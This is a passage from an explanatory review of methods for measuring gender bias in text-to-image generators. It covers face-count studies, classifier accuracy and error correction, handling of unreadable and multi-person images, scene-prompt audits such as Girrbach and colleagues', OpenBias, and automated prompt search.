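| 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is close to the workforce at both ends of the range of professions but underrepresents women in the middle, where jobs are fairly balanced. An average over all professions would hide this pattern. The percentages only approximate the female share, since an image of a woman can be assigned to a cluster that consists mostly of men. Such assignments are unlikely to explain a result as low as DALL-E 2's 6% for the middle fifth.

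The DALL-E 2 figures also conflict with an observation by Bianchi and colleagues, who wrote that DALL-E's occupation pictures showed a range of masculine and feminine features and credited OpenAI's added safeguards. They based this on looking at examples and gave no count. Luccioni and colleagues had access only through OpenAI's programming interface and couldn't tell whether the company was altering prompts behind it. The two groups may have tested different versions of the system. The count is stronger evidence than the observation, but only for the version Luccioni and colleagues tested.

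### Later face counts

AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 close-ups for each of 32 professions, so the margin of error from sampling is at most one percentage point for each profession. Men were the majority in 20 of the 25 professions plotted in the main results, and made up about 90% or more of the images in 16, including doctors and professors. Nurses and secretaries were among the five with a female majority.

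They also ran the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times, and 65% of the results were men. To find out whether the training data could explain this, they classified 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the collection of captioned web images behind Stable Diffusion, and found an even split between men and women. They conclude that the data can't fully account for the model's bias. However, they had selected the training images by keywords that included "woman" and "man" as well as "person", so the pictures captioned "person", which are the most relevant to the prompt, could still be mostly of men.

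Dehdashtian and colleagues compared images of doctors from three generations of models, then added a nationality to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of men.

| Model | "Doctor" | "Indian doctor" | "Iranian doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78 | 98 | 100 |
| FLUX.1 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

Stable Diffusion 3 seems less gender-biased than earlier models when the prompt names only a job, but its bias rises by 20 points or more when the prompt adds a nationality. That increase is too large to be chance with about 100 images per cell, and a face test that uses only job titles would miss it. Dehdashtian and colleagues guess that the developers balanced the training images for doctors after public criticism, and they point out that nobody can do this for every combination of job and nationality.

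Comparisons between models also depend on identical prompts. When Dehdashtian and colleagues tested nationalities, they used a single prompt template for the two newer models. Stable Diffusion 2 tended to produce torsos or poor pictures with that template, so they instead picked at random from several templates, some of which asked for a portrait or a front view. The wording could therefore explain part of the difference between the old model and the new ones.

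Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied the face count to prompts in several languages. According to Luna and colleagues, Friedrich's team labelled the images with FairFace and computed the mean absolute deviation. The first step can be harder in another language because a neutral template may not exist. In German, a male chef is a "Koch" and a female chef is a "Köchin". "Koch" can also be the general term, so if a model generates mostly men for it, the cause could be either the model's associations or a literal reading of the word.

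### Face metrics that don't count gender

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), as described by AlDahoul and colleagues, compared pictures instead of labelling them. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person" and then replaced "a person" with a man, a woman or someone of nonbinary gender. They measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the neutral pictures and those of each gendered set. A higher similarity to the pictures of men means that the model's default depiction of a person is closer to its depiction of a man. The pictures for "person" mostly showed light-skinned Western men.

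This method can include a third gender without a classifier that recognises it, because the prompt supplies the category. However, its results are harder to interpret than a count. A difference in similarity cannot be converted into a number of women, and CLIP embeddings also reflect hair, lighting and any visible background. Front-facing close-ups suit this comparison because they keep those influences small.

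Counts also don't measure variety within each gender. A model could repeat the same male doctor and the same female doctor in equal numbers and get a perfect score. Dehdashtian and colleagues designed a second metric, WALS, for this case. It finds the main directions in which the embeddings of a batch of images vary and measures how closely they align with the direction from, say, "a photo of a woman" to "a photo of a man". A higher value means more variation along that direction. The researchers recommend reporting WALS with the stereotype score because Stable Diffusion 3 had lower stereotype scores for some attributes but also tended to produce less variety.

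Other researchers measure how generated images affect viewers. Sim and colleagues (2025) gave an implicit association test to people who had seen generated images and to people who had not. Participants sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when "man" and "science" share a key than when "woman" and "science" do, researchers take that as a sign of an automatic association between men and science. Luna and colleagues list the test as a downstream task metric, separate from Sim and colleagues' count of female and male faces.

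AlDahoul and colleagues asked for explicit estimates instead. They showed participants in the United States six generated faces of accountants, mathematicians or tailors, either all men or three men and three women. Participants then estimated the percentage of men in that profession in the United States. Compared with a group of 135 who saw no pictures, people who saw only men gave higher estimates, and people who saw the balanced set gave lower ones. Whether the researchers said that the pictures came from an AI or from an artist made no significant difference.

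The experiment shows that faces alone, without any setting, can shift what people say about a job. It doesn't show how long the shift lasts, because the question came right after the pictures. Participants also had to state the perceived gender of each face first, which drew their attention to gender. AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate is more accurate only if people had overestimated the share of men.

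### What a close-up controls for and what it removes

Close-ups make occupations comparable. Each picture shows one person at roughly the same size, usually facing the camera, so the classifier works under similar conditions for a chef and a pilot. Clothes and tools are also less likely to influence the label. Because nearly every picture has one readable face, AlDahoul and colleagues could classify hundreds of thousands of images automatically.

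The control is incomplete because a face image can contain some context even if the metric ignores it. Luccioni and colleagues tried "Close up of" in their prompts, then chose "Photo portrait of" because it gave more realistic results. Their pictures of professions often had a workplace in the background. Dehdashtian and colleagues used faces plus a margin that could include headwear and clothing above the chest. In the FLUX.1 pictures, they saw American flags behind some Americans, and indoor backgrounds more often for Americans and Iranians than for Indians and Mexicans.

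Smiles and head tilt can be measured in a close-up, but most clothing is out of frame. When Cho and colleagues specified gender in their prompts to Stable Diffusion, BLIP-2 detected a suit in 35% of the pictures of working men and 19% of those of working women. Cropping these pictures to the face would remove nearly all of the suit but might not change the gender labels.

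## How accurately can gender be read from a face and from a full scene?

Programs label gender in simple pictures of one worker almost exactly as people do. For *EquiSteer* (2026), which presents a method for balancing the people in generated images, two annotators labelled 200 pictures from prompts such as "A photo of a pilot". CLIP agreed with each annotator at least 97% of the time. In a larger comparison, CLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same label to 98.4% of one generator's pictures and 99.7% of another's. The researchers first removed every picture that GPT-4o marked as uncertain, so these figures cover the easy cases. Full scenes contain more hard cases, such as a cook seen from behind or two cooks at the same stove.

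### Seven detectors and 6,000 hand-labelled images

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared common labelling tools with human judgement. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that began "a photo of one real person" and added a profession (40 prompts), a personality trait (30), an activity (10), an object (10) or a place (10). Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each made 20 images per prompt. Two annotators separately labelled all 6,000 images, then discussed their disagreements. If they still disagreed, the image counted as unreadable.

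On average, 12.48% of the images were unreadable: 18.3% for SDXL, 7.2% for SD3 and 11.95% for Dreamlike. Every prompt asked for one person, and prompts for groups would probably produce more unreadable images.

The bias scores below come from the hand labels. Each score is the absolute count gap averaged over prompts, so 0 means each prompt's images are evenly split by gender and 1 means each prompt's images show only one gender.

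| Prompt type | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.713 |
| Personality | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
| Activity | 0.802 | 0.755 | 0.500 |
| Object | 0.572 | 0.706 | 0.724 |
| Place | 0.576 | 0.619 | 0.554 |
| All prompts | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |

With 20 images per prompt, even an unbiased model would score about 0.18 by chance, so all of these scores reflect a real skew. Every chef from SDXL and SD3 whose gender could be read was a man. Lyu and colleagues don't break down the unreadable images or the detectors' errors by prompt type, so we can't tell from their results whether gender is harder to read in an image of a person at a beach than in one of a lawyer.

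They then ran seven existing detectors and their own, CLIP-Enhance, on the same images. The last column shows how far each detector's bias score was from the hand-labelled score for SDXL, SD3 and Dreamlike, in that order.

| Detector | Readable images kept | Unreadable images removed | Men correct | Women correct | Error in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8%, −4.0%, −4.9% |
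| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +9.0%, +8.8%, +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +8.1%, +4.7%, +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +5.9%, +3.4%, +4.9% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% | +2.1%, no result, −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% | +0.9%, −1.9%, −2.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | +1.5%, −0.5%, −5.5% |
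| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% | +0.5%, −1.2%, −0.5% |

Every detector classified men's gender more accurately than women's. The accuracy figures cover only the readable images that each detector kept, which can make a poor detector look good. CLIP-Prob, Lyu and colleagues' version of a method from Seshadri and colleagues, discards images that CLIP labels with low confidence. It correctly labelled 98.2% of the people in the images it kept, but it discarded 81% of the readable images. It also overestimated Dreamlike's bias by 26.95% (0.801 instead of 0.631).

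Chance probably explains much of that overestimate. About 1,000 readable images remained for 300 combinations of prompt and model, or roughly three each. With three images per prompt, even an unbiased model would have an average count gap of 0.5.

An accurate overall score can also hide errors on individual prompts. MiVOLO, a classifier that crops the picture to the whole person, came within 3% of the correct bias score for every model. But its scores for individual prompts were off by 0.07 to 0.21 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for FairFace. MiVOLO's errors partly cancelled out in the overall score, but they still matter to someone measuring bias for a single occupation, such as chefs.

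### Why CLIP labels a picture with no face

CLIP labels gender by choosing whichever of two captions is closer to the image, so it assigns a gender to every image, even one of an empty kitchen. A confidence threshold doesn't fully solve this problem, because the probability only compares the two captions with each other and doesn't measure whether either describes the picture.

CLIP-Uncertain adds captions that first check whether the picture is closer to "a photo of a person" or "a photo of an object", and then offer a third choice for a person of uncertain gender. This removed fewer than half of the unreadable images and also removed a third of the readable ones. BLIP-2 answers a question in words, so it can avoid giving a gender, but it did so about as often for readable images (36%) as for unreadable ones (38%).

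A face detector is more useful because it separately checks whether the picture contains a face. If it finds none, the gender classifier never receives the picture. FairFace and the commercial service Face++ both work this way, and each removed more than 70% of the unreadable images while keeping about 98% of the readable ones.

Lyu and colleagues therefore combined face detection with CLIP in a method called CLIP-Enhance. It first discards images without a detectable face. It then draws a box around each person and discards the image if the second-largest box has more than half the area of the largest. Finally, it crops the image to the main person and uses CLIP to classify that person's gender.

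At the published rates, this filter discards about 620 of the roughly 750 unreadable images, along with about 130 readable ones. The other 130 or so unreadable images pass through and are still assigned a gender. These figures may somewhat overstate the filter's accuracy, because Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying errors on the same images they used to test it.

The filter also removes people seen from behind and pictures in which two people are equally prominent, so most of the remaining pictures show one visible person. That is reasonable for counting chefs by gender, but it would discard nearly all of Wan and Chang's pictures of a CEO beside an assistant, where the bias is in who gets which role.

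### Close-ups of unhappy women

Classifiers can also fail badly on close-ups. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts for a "front photo" of a man or woman of a stated race, usually with a trait such as "happy" or "unintelligent". The study cropped each picture to the face and ran three classifiers on it.

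DeepFace correctly classified 68.7% of the "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. InsightFace's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 28.5%. The two classifiers were correct for only 9.7% and 12.3% of the newer model's "unhappy" women and labeled the rest as men. DeepFace was correct for at least 98.5% of men, whatever the trait.

A label counts as "correct" if it matches the gender word in the prompt. Some of the "unhappy" women might also look like men to a human viewer, and those errors would be the generator's fault. But FairFace classified 91.3% of the older model's "unhappy" women as women, so most of the faces contained usable cues. Doh and colleagues observed that the newer model's "unhappy" women also looked older and wore no make-up. InsightFace and DeepFace may rely more on features such as age and make-up than FairFace does.

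This matters for occupational tests because expression and grooming vary with the job. If a model generates stern judges and smiling receptionists, a classifier that misclassifies unsmiling women as men will exaggerate the gender gap between the two jobs.

This also matters for Gupta and Brown's result, which relied on DeepFace. They argue that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain away their figure of 76.4% men. Doh and colleagues found such an error in Stable Diffusion 2.1 faces with no trait in the prompt, where DeepFace was correct for 99.6% of men and 51.1% of women. However, one of Gupta and Brown's researchers checked 50 of their images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which would be very unlikely if DeepFace were misreading half the women.

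With only 50 images checked, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 14%. If every error labeled a woman as a man, the share of men would fall from 76.4% to about 62%, still a clear majority. The finding that 57.6% of images for historically female occupations show men is less secure, because the same error would reduce that share to about 44%.

They also report that DeepFace detected a face in every image. But they had turned off the setting that makes the program stop when it finds no face, so having a label for every image is weak evidence that every image contains a face.

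Uneven errors can make gender appear to change when it hasn't. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *New Job, New Gender?*, had image models edit photographs of real people using prompts such as "a photo of a lawyer", and used Face++ to check whether the person's gender changed. At the accuracy that Lyu and colleagues measured, 23% of women would appear to become men, but only 2% of men would appear to become women, even if the edits changed nobody's gender. Edited photographs may be easier to read than fully generated pictures, so the real error could be smaller. In a human evaluation, Wang and colleagues' whole method, which also covers race and age, was 90.8% accurate.

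### Correcting a count for known errors

If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the count. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, start from the two ways in which an image can receive the label "female": it shows a woman and the classifier is right, or it shows a man and the classifier is wrong. Let p be the true female share, and let a and b be the classifier's accuracy on women and on men. On average,

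observed female share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed female share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1).

Suppose 1,000 images show 300 women and 700 men, and the classifier is right for 90% of women and 98% of men. It labels 270 women and 14 men as female, so the observed share of women is 28.4%. Correcting for the classifier's error rates gives (0.284 − 0.02)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.264/0.88 = 0.30, which is the true share.

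The same classifier would make an all-male occupation look 2% female and an all-female one look 90% female. It shrinks every difference between occupations to 88% of its true size. Such label errors therefore tend to make a model look less skewed than it is. Consistent with this, plain CLIP underestimated the bias of all three models in Lyu and colleagues' test. In the *EquiSteer* data, SDXL's average distance from parity was also slightly smaller with CLIP's labels (0.399) than with GPT-4o's (0.415).

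Teo and colleagues tested the correction on thousands of hand-labelled images. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator that takes no prompt. A classifier that was right for 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men estimated this share at 61.0%, and the correction raised the estimate to 63.8%. For Stable Diffusion with the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the hand-labelled share of women was 18.6%. CLIP estimated 20.3%, which the correction lowered to 18.7%. CLIP's errors made the share of women too high because there were many more men than women to misclassify.

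They warn that some published improvements in fairness are smaller than errors of this size. One earlier method reported a relative improvement of 2.35%, while the smallest relative error in their tests on StyleGAN2 and a similar face generator was 4.98%. This comparison is too pessimistic when researchers use the same classifier before and after a change. If the classifier's accuracy stays the same, the measured improvement is smaller than the real one but in the same direction. The problem is more serious if the change also affects how easily the classifier recognizes women, for example by giving them less make-up.

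The correction requires knowing the classifier's accuracy on the images being measured. Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy on photographs of celebrities, which worked because their prompts also produced faces. That accuracy might not hold for kitchen scenes. In the example above, if the classifier were right for only 80% of women in kitchens, the observed share would be 25.4%. Correcting it with the 90% measured on portraits would give 26.6% instead of the true 30%. The safest approach is to measure accuracy on a hand-labelled random sample of the same images.

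The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by a + b − 1. In the example, the margin of error grows by 14%. With DeepFace's accuracy on "unhappy" women from the newer Stable Diffusion model, the margin would grow about twelvefold, making the result useless.

### What unreadable images could hide

The correction applies only to images that have a label. Unreadable images leave a range of possible values for the female share, as in the earlier batch of 24 images. If 100 images show 60 men and 20 women and the other 20 are unreadable, the female share is 25% among readable images. Across all 100, it could be anywhere from 20%, if the unreadable images all counted as men, to 40%, if they all counted as women. The width of this range always equals the proportion of unreadable images.

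The table applies the same calculation to Lyu and colleagues' hand labels.

| Model | Female share of readable images | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 15.8% | 12.9% | 31.2% |
| SD3 | 21.6% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| Dreamlike | 44.5% | 39.2% | 51.1% |

SD3 appears to generate more women than SDXL, but the ranges overlap, so SDXL could generate more once the unreadable images are counted. These ranges assume that each unreadable image shows one person whose gender is hidden. Researchers should count images without people, such as an empty kitchen, separately and leave them out of the range.

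Unreadable images may also be more common for one gender. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, Claude answered "unclear" for 13% of women and 1% of men. At those rates, an evenly split batch would appear 47% female after the unclear images were dropped. When one method was used to change how people were depicted, the rates were 21% and 0.5%, which would make an even split appear 44% female. A researcher could mistake this drop for a change in how many women the model generates.

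Some researchers replace unreadable images instead of dropping them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital professions, replaced 68 of its 15,000 images because they showed two people or nobody, too few to affect the result much. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) regenerated images until all the annotators agreed on a gender. Replacing images gives a complete set of labels but recovers none of the missing information. The replacements also have to be readable, so the expected female share in the example is still 25%, and a reader who sees only the final count can't calculate the range.

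The wording of the question can also hide the problem. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used an AI system to judge whether each of 965 pictures showed a man. With a yes-or-no question, an unreadable picture can fall into the same category as a woman. If that happened to all 20 unreadable pictures in the example, the result would be 40% "not men", the top of the possible range.

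### When the setting supplies the gender

A person checked 140 of those AI judgements and agreed with 135. The disagreements were typically about ambiguous pictures, such as ones with an obscured face, and the person was more willing than the AI to infer a gender. When a face isn't visible, people and programs can both use hair, build and clothing instead. They can also use the setting, which makes the measurement partly circular. If a program labels a figure under a car as a man because the picture shows a garage, it will report that the generator draws male mechanics whether or not the figure looks male.

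The 100 images above show how large this effect could be. Suppose prompts for a mechanic and a nursery teacher each produce 60 people who are clearly men, 20 who are clearly women and 20 seen from behind whose gender is unclear. A program that guesses from the setting could label all 20 unclear mechanics as men and all 20 unclear teachers as women. It would then count 20% of mechanics and 40% of teachers as women, even though the clear cases had the same gender split in both jobs.

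None of the studies discussed here measured this effect directly. In Lyu and colleagues' data, CLIP labelled every unreadable image and still underestimated the overall bias, which suggests that guessing from stereotypes didn't dominate the total. It could still affect the results for individual prompts. Researchers could test for it by covering the person in each picture and running CLIP again. If CLIP still labelled garages "male" and nurseries "female", the setting alone would be enough to produce those labels.

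Using several models only partly helps. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds gender labels to people in web images, instructed several models to answer only if they were sure and could see cues about the person's gender. It then relied on agreement between the models, because a single model's labels can reflect spurious correlations. But if all the models have learned to associate garages with men, they can all give the same wrong label. Human agreement has the same weakness. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the researchers agreed unanimously about the people in surgical masks, but they may have judged by what they expected of a surgeon rather than by the eyes and build.

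Cropping removes some of the context, at a cost:

| Input to the classifier | What it can use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Face, body, clothes, objects and room | The setting or another person may determine the label |
| Cropped person | Face, body and clothes | A uniform or tool may still suggest a gender |
| Cropped face | Facial features and perhaps some hair | Small or turned faces become unreadable, and fewer cues remain |

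Lyu and colleagues' results favour cropping to the person. CLIP's accuracy on whole images was 90.2% for women and 97.5% for men. With CLIP-Enhance, which crops to the person, it rose to 92.4% and 99.0%. However, CLIP-Enhance also filtered out difficult images, so cropping may not account for the whole gain. The choice of classifier can matter as much as the crop. MiVOLO also crops to the person, but it was right for only 81.4% of women, and the three classifiers used on Doh and colleagues' cropped faces gave very different results.

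### Several people in one picture

For a picture of a group, the researcher also has to decide whose gender counts. Suppose ten kitchen pictures include six of a man alone, two of a woman alone and two of a man with two women working behind him. The female share depends on the rule:

| Rule | Women / people counted | Female share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop pictures with several people | 2/8 | 25% |
| Count only the largest person | 2/10 | 20% |
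| Count every visible face | 6/14 | 43% |

CLIP-Enhance combines the first two rules. It drops the picture if any of the four women in the background is more than half the man's size. Otherwise, it keeps the picture and counts only the man.

Asking one question about the whole picture creates a different problem when the picture shows both a man and a woman. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of grammatical gender, asked three models for the gender of the "person(s)" and allowed the answers "male", "female" and "neither", none of which fits such a picture. It accepted a gender if at least two models agreed on it, and otherwise recorded "neither" and left the picture out of the share. The labels for LAION-400M include a "mixed" category, so these pictures can still be identified in the results.

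In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) generated pictures of two to four people, cropped every detected face, labelled each one with FairFace and added up the labels across all the pictures. This uses much more of each scene, but it still leaves out anyone whose face the detector misses.

A total can also be balanced either because half the pictures show only men and half only women, or because every picture shows both. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön therefore add a diversity score for each picture, which is 0 if everyone belongs to the same group and 1 if the people are as mixed as their number allows. Their groups combine race with gender, so a picture of four men of different races scores 1. A researcher interested only in gender would have to recalculate the score with two groups.

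Counting faces also makes a sample look larger than it is. People in the same picture come from the same prompt and random seed, and the model may often give them the same gender. Three hundred faces from 100 group pictures can provide less evidence than 300 separate portraits, so the margin of error should reflect how much the results vary between pictures.

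## What do scene images show about who appears in them?

Almost all the pictures generated from the prompt "A person who is mowing the lawn" show men, although the prompt mentions no gender or job. Prompts for everyday scenes like this one cover situations that occupational tests leave out. But they also produce more pictures with no recognizable person and more with several people, which makes the results harder to compare.

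### From baby care to mowing the lawn

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, collected 3,217 prompts of four kinds:

- 1,405 activities, from phrases in which American crowdworkers described what they had recently done
- 737 places, from a database of scene types
- 500 common physical objects
- 575 occupations, from the list kept by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

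A language model fitted each item into a template, giving prompts such as "a person in the alley" or "a person working as a carpenter". Each prompt had five versions, which began with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Two Flux models and three recent Stable Diffusion models each made 40 images from every version of every prompt, for a total of 3,217,000 images across the five models.

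A detector then drew a box around every person, and a question-answering model labelled the contents of each box "female", "male" or "unclear". Because that model received only the contents of the box, most of the background, such as a lawn or kitchen, could not influence the label. The researchers discarded images with no person, images in which nobody's gender was clear, and images with at least one man and one woman. If fewer than 100 of a model's 200 images for a prompt remained, they dropped the prompt for that model. This left 2,293,295 images, 71% of the total.

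They calculated the female share for each prompt, then averaged it within each cluster of similar prompts and across the five models. The table shows some of the most one-sided clusters.

| Prompts about | High female share | Low female share |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, car maintenance 8% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60%, shops 55% | Car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7%, industrial sites 9% |
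| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77%, furniture 64% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26%, musical instruments 27% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90%, care work 86% | Installation 0%, construction 1%, woodwork 1% |

Most object prompts produced a mixture of women and men, most often with about 40% women. Occupation prompts mostly produced one gender or the other, usually men. Researchers who test only occupations therefore see these models' most one-sided results. Place prompts also leaned heavily towards men. Even schools, the most female cluster of places, fell short of the 70% female share that Girrbach and colleagues require to call a cluster female-dominated.

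Women made up 68% of the people shown doing laundry and 66% of those washing dishes, but 5% of those doing household chores outdoors. Men were the majority in activities related to paid work, except for teaching (63% female), work with animals (62%) and writing (59%).

The cluster figures depend on which prompts the clustering program groups together. Mowing has a female share of 3% in the main analysis but about 15% in the analysis of chores, which clustered 105 activities instead of 1,405. Both figures show a strong skew, but neither is precise enough to compare with, say, a female share of 8% for another activity.

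For 365 of the occupations, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the images with the American workforce. Their figures imply that, depending on the model, the images exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of male-majority jobs, but exaggerated the female majority in only 41% to 63% of female-majority jobs. The researchers suspect that the models also exaggerate the gender split in everyday activities, but they had no statistics to test this. Time-use surveys record who does the laundry and yard work in some countries, so a comparison should be possible for at least some chores.

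### Which pictures survive the filter

The 29% of images that the researchers discarded did not come evenly from the four groups.

| Prompts about | Images kept, Flux | Prompts kept, Flux | Images kept, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 187,079 of 281,000 (67%) | 1,149 of 1,405 | 62% |
| Places | 100,125 of 147,400 (68%) | 632 of 737 | 76% |
| Objects | 58,387 of 100,000 (58%) | 395 of 500 | 64% |
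| Occupations | 110,989 of 115,000 (97%) | 574 of 575 | 94% |

About half of the object images that Flux lost came from the 105 prompts that were dropped entirely. Flux's object results therefore cover only the objects it reliably draws with a readable person. The set of objects also differs between models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large kept 476 object prompts, so its average includes objects missing from Flux's. A fair comparison uses only the prompts kept for every model, as Girrbach and colleagues did when they calculated the correlations between models. These correlations were very high, so largely the same prompts tend to produce images of women across models.

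Missing images also make the object shares less certain. For Flux, object prompts that remained in the analysis kept an average of 148 of their 200 images, while occupation prompts kept 193. Suppose that 40% of the kept images show women for both kinds of prompt. If every missing image showed one person of hidden gender, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 56% for an object and from 39% to 42% for an occupation. The real uncertainty is smaller because many of the missing images show nobody or both genders. Across all groups, 302,829 of the 923,705 discarded images had people in them but no clear gender.

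Discarding pictures that show both genders can skew the measured gender ratio. If a model draws two people in every picture, and each is independently a woman with a probability of 40%, then 16% of its pictures show two women, 36% show two men and 48% show one of each. Discarding the mixed pictures leaves a female share of 16/52, or 31%. With three people per picture, the share would be 23%. A model with the same 40% probability would therefore appear more male-skewed in crowded scenes than in portraits.

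This could explain part of the male skew in places such as stations and stadiums, where other people naturally appear. The detector drew 5.7 million boxes in 3.2 million images, so pictures of several people must have been common. The effect is probably weaker than in the example, because background figures were often labeled "unclear", which doesn't disqualify a picture. Recalculating the results using only pictures that show one person would show how much of the skew remains.

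The filter matters most for activities that involve a parent and a son, where the female share is about 2%. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the word "son" in the prompts. But the filter removes pictures of a mother with her son, because they show both genders, and keeps pictures of a father with his son. This makes a low female share almost certain, whichever parent the model draws more often.

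### Finding biases without choosing them in advance

Girrbach and colleagues decided beforehand to look for gender, whereas the tool in *OpenBias* (2024) uses a language model to list possible biases for each caption. For a caption about a traffic officer, the language model could list the officer's gender, along with the question "What is the gender of the officer?" and the possible answers. An image generator then makes several pictures from the caption, and a visual question answering model answers the question for each one.

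The tool then computes a severity score from the entropy of the answers. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. It is 0 if they are all the same and reaches its maximum if each is equally common. The score is

severity = 1 − (entropy of the answers / maximum possible entropy),

so 0 means an even spread and 1 means that every picture got the same answer. With two genders, this equals the divergence from a uniform distribution in bits, one of the formulas used for face images, so it too ignores which gender is in the majority.

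*OpenBias* distinguishes context-aware from context-free bias severity. The context-aware score is calculated separately on the images for each caption and then averaged. The context-free score pools the images from all captions before scoring, so opposite skews can cancel out. A high context-aware score with a low context-free score therefore means that gender depends on the scene. If both scores are high, the model favours one gender almost regardless of the scene.

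OpenBias's answers agreed with those of the FairFace classifier and with human judgement, but the tool can only measure the biases its language model suggests. *MineTheGap* (2025), which describes a rival method, gives the example caption "A person wears purple and black striped socks." For this caption, OpenBias suggested only a question about the colour of the socks, purple or black, and none about the person. A gender audit should therefore include the gender question for every caption that mentions a person, instead of relying on the language model to suggest it.

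In *AutoDebias* (2025), OpenBias detected biases with 31.1% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the paper's own method. The test setup favoured the newer method because its developers selected images that contained only the target biases, whereas OpenBias judges all the images a prompt produces.

### Searching for words that change the gender

A fixed list of prompts can also miss wording that has a large effect. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a language model write prompts piece by piece, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step, their program scores the possible continuations by

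log P(prompt) + λ × log P(target gender).

The first term is higher for natural-sounding text. To compute the second, the program starts generating images from the unfinished prompt, applies a gender classifier to the image model's internal activations, and averages over ten samples. λ sets the weight of the target gender relative to natural wording. The program keeps the ten best continuations and repeats these steps until the prompt is complete.

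Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompts about occupations, and also about a person with an object, doing an activity, in a "context" or in a place. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and published the percentages of all images labelled male and female. These often add up to less than 100%, presumably because some images had no readable face. The table converts them to the female share of labelled images, with the percentage of images that were labelled in brackets.

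| Prompts about | No search | Search for men | Search for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0% (10%) | 33% (80%) | 78% (90%) |
| Activity | 50% (70%) | 9% (80%) | 52% (100%) |
| Context | 50% (70%) | 11% (90%) | 69% (100%) |
| Place | 45% (80%) | 36% (100%) | 53% (100%) |

The search for men nearly eliminated women from images of activities and contexts. The search for women had a smaller effect than the published percentages suggest. For activities, it raised women from 35% to 52% of all images, but men also rose from 35% to 48%. The prompts mostly made people easier to label, and women's share of the labelled images hardly changed. For objects, 90% of the images had no label before the search, so there is no usable baseline.

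Among the occupational prompts, small changes in wording sometimes went with large changes in the share of men. A "hipster barista, wearing a plaid shirt and serving coffee" was always a man, while a barista serving coffee "in a cozy café" was a man 56% of the time. A medical professional in a lab coat was a man in 67% of pictures when holding a stethoscope and in 30% when holding a clipboard. But with only about ten pictures per prompt, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between stethoscope and clipboard about 18% of the time, so the pattern across many prompts is more reliable than any single pair.

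Some of the prompts also hint at gender. The researchers used a language model to help remove prompts that gave it away, but one of their printed examples for women describes a cat sitting on the person's "breasts", and another refers to a doctor and "her patient's well-being". Hints like these may account for part of the measured effect.

Plitsis and colleagues also tried simply asking the language model for prompts that subtly favour one gender, and on newer models the search did not always do better. With SDXL, the best search produced 83% women, compared with 50% for asking, and 95% men, compared with 90%. With Flux, asking produced 68% women, compared with 53% for the best search, and 81% men, compared with 68%. Asking also did better for both genders with Stable Diffusion 3.5. To save computing time, the researchers ran the searches on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 with one sample per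 step instead of ten, which may have weakened them. The search also needs a model's internal activations, so outsiders can't run it on closed models such as DALL-E, although they can try the resulting prompts there.

Because this kind of search looks for extreme cases, it can show that an innocent-looking prompt produces almost only men, but not how often ordinary users write such prompts. The averages from Girrbach and colleagues come closer to showing that, at least for the activities, which real people had described.

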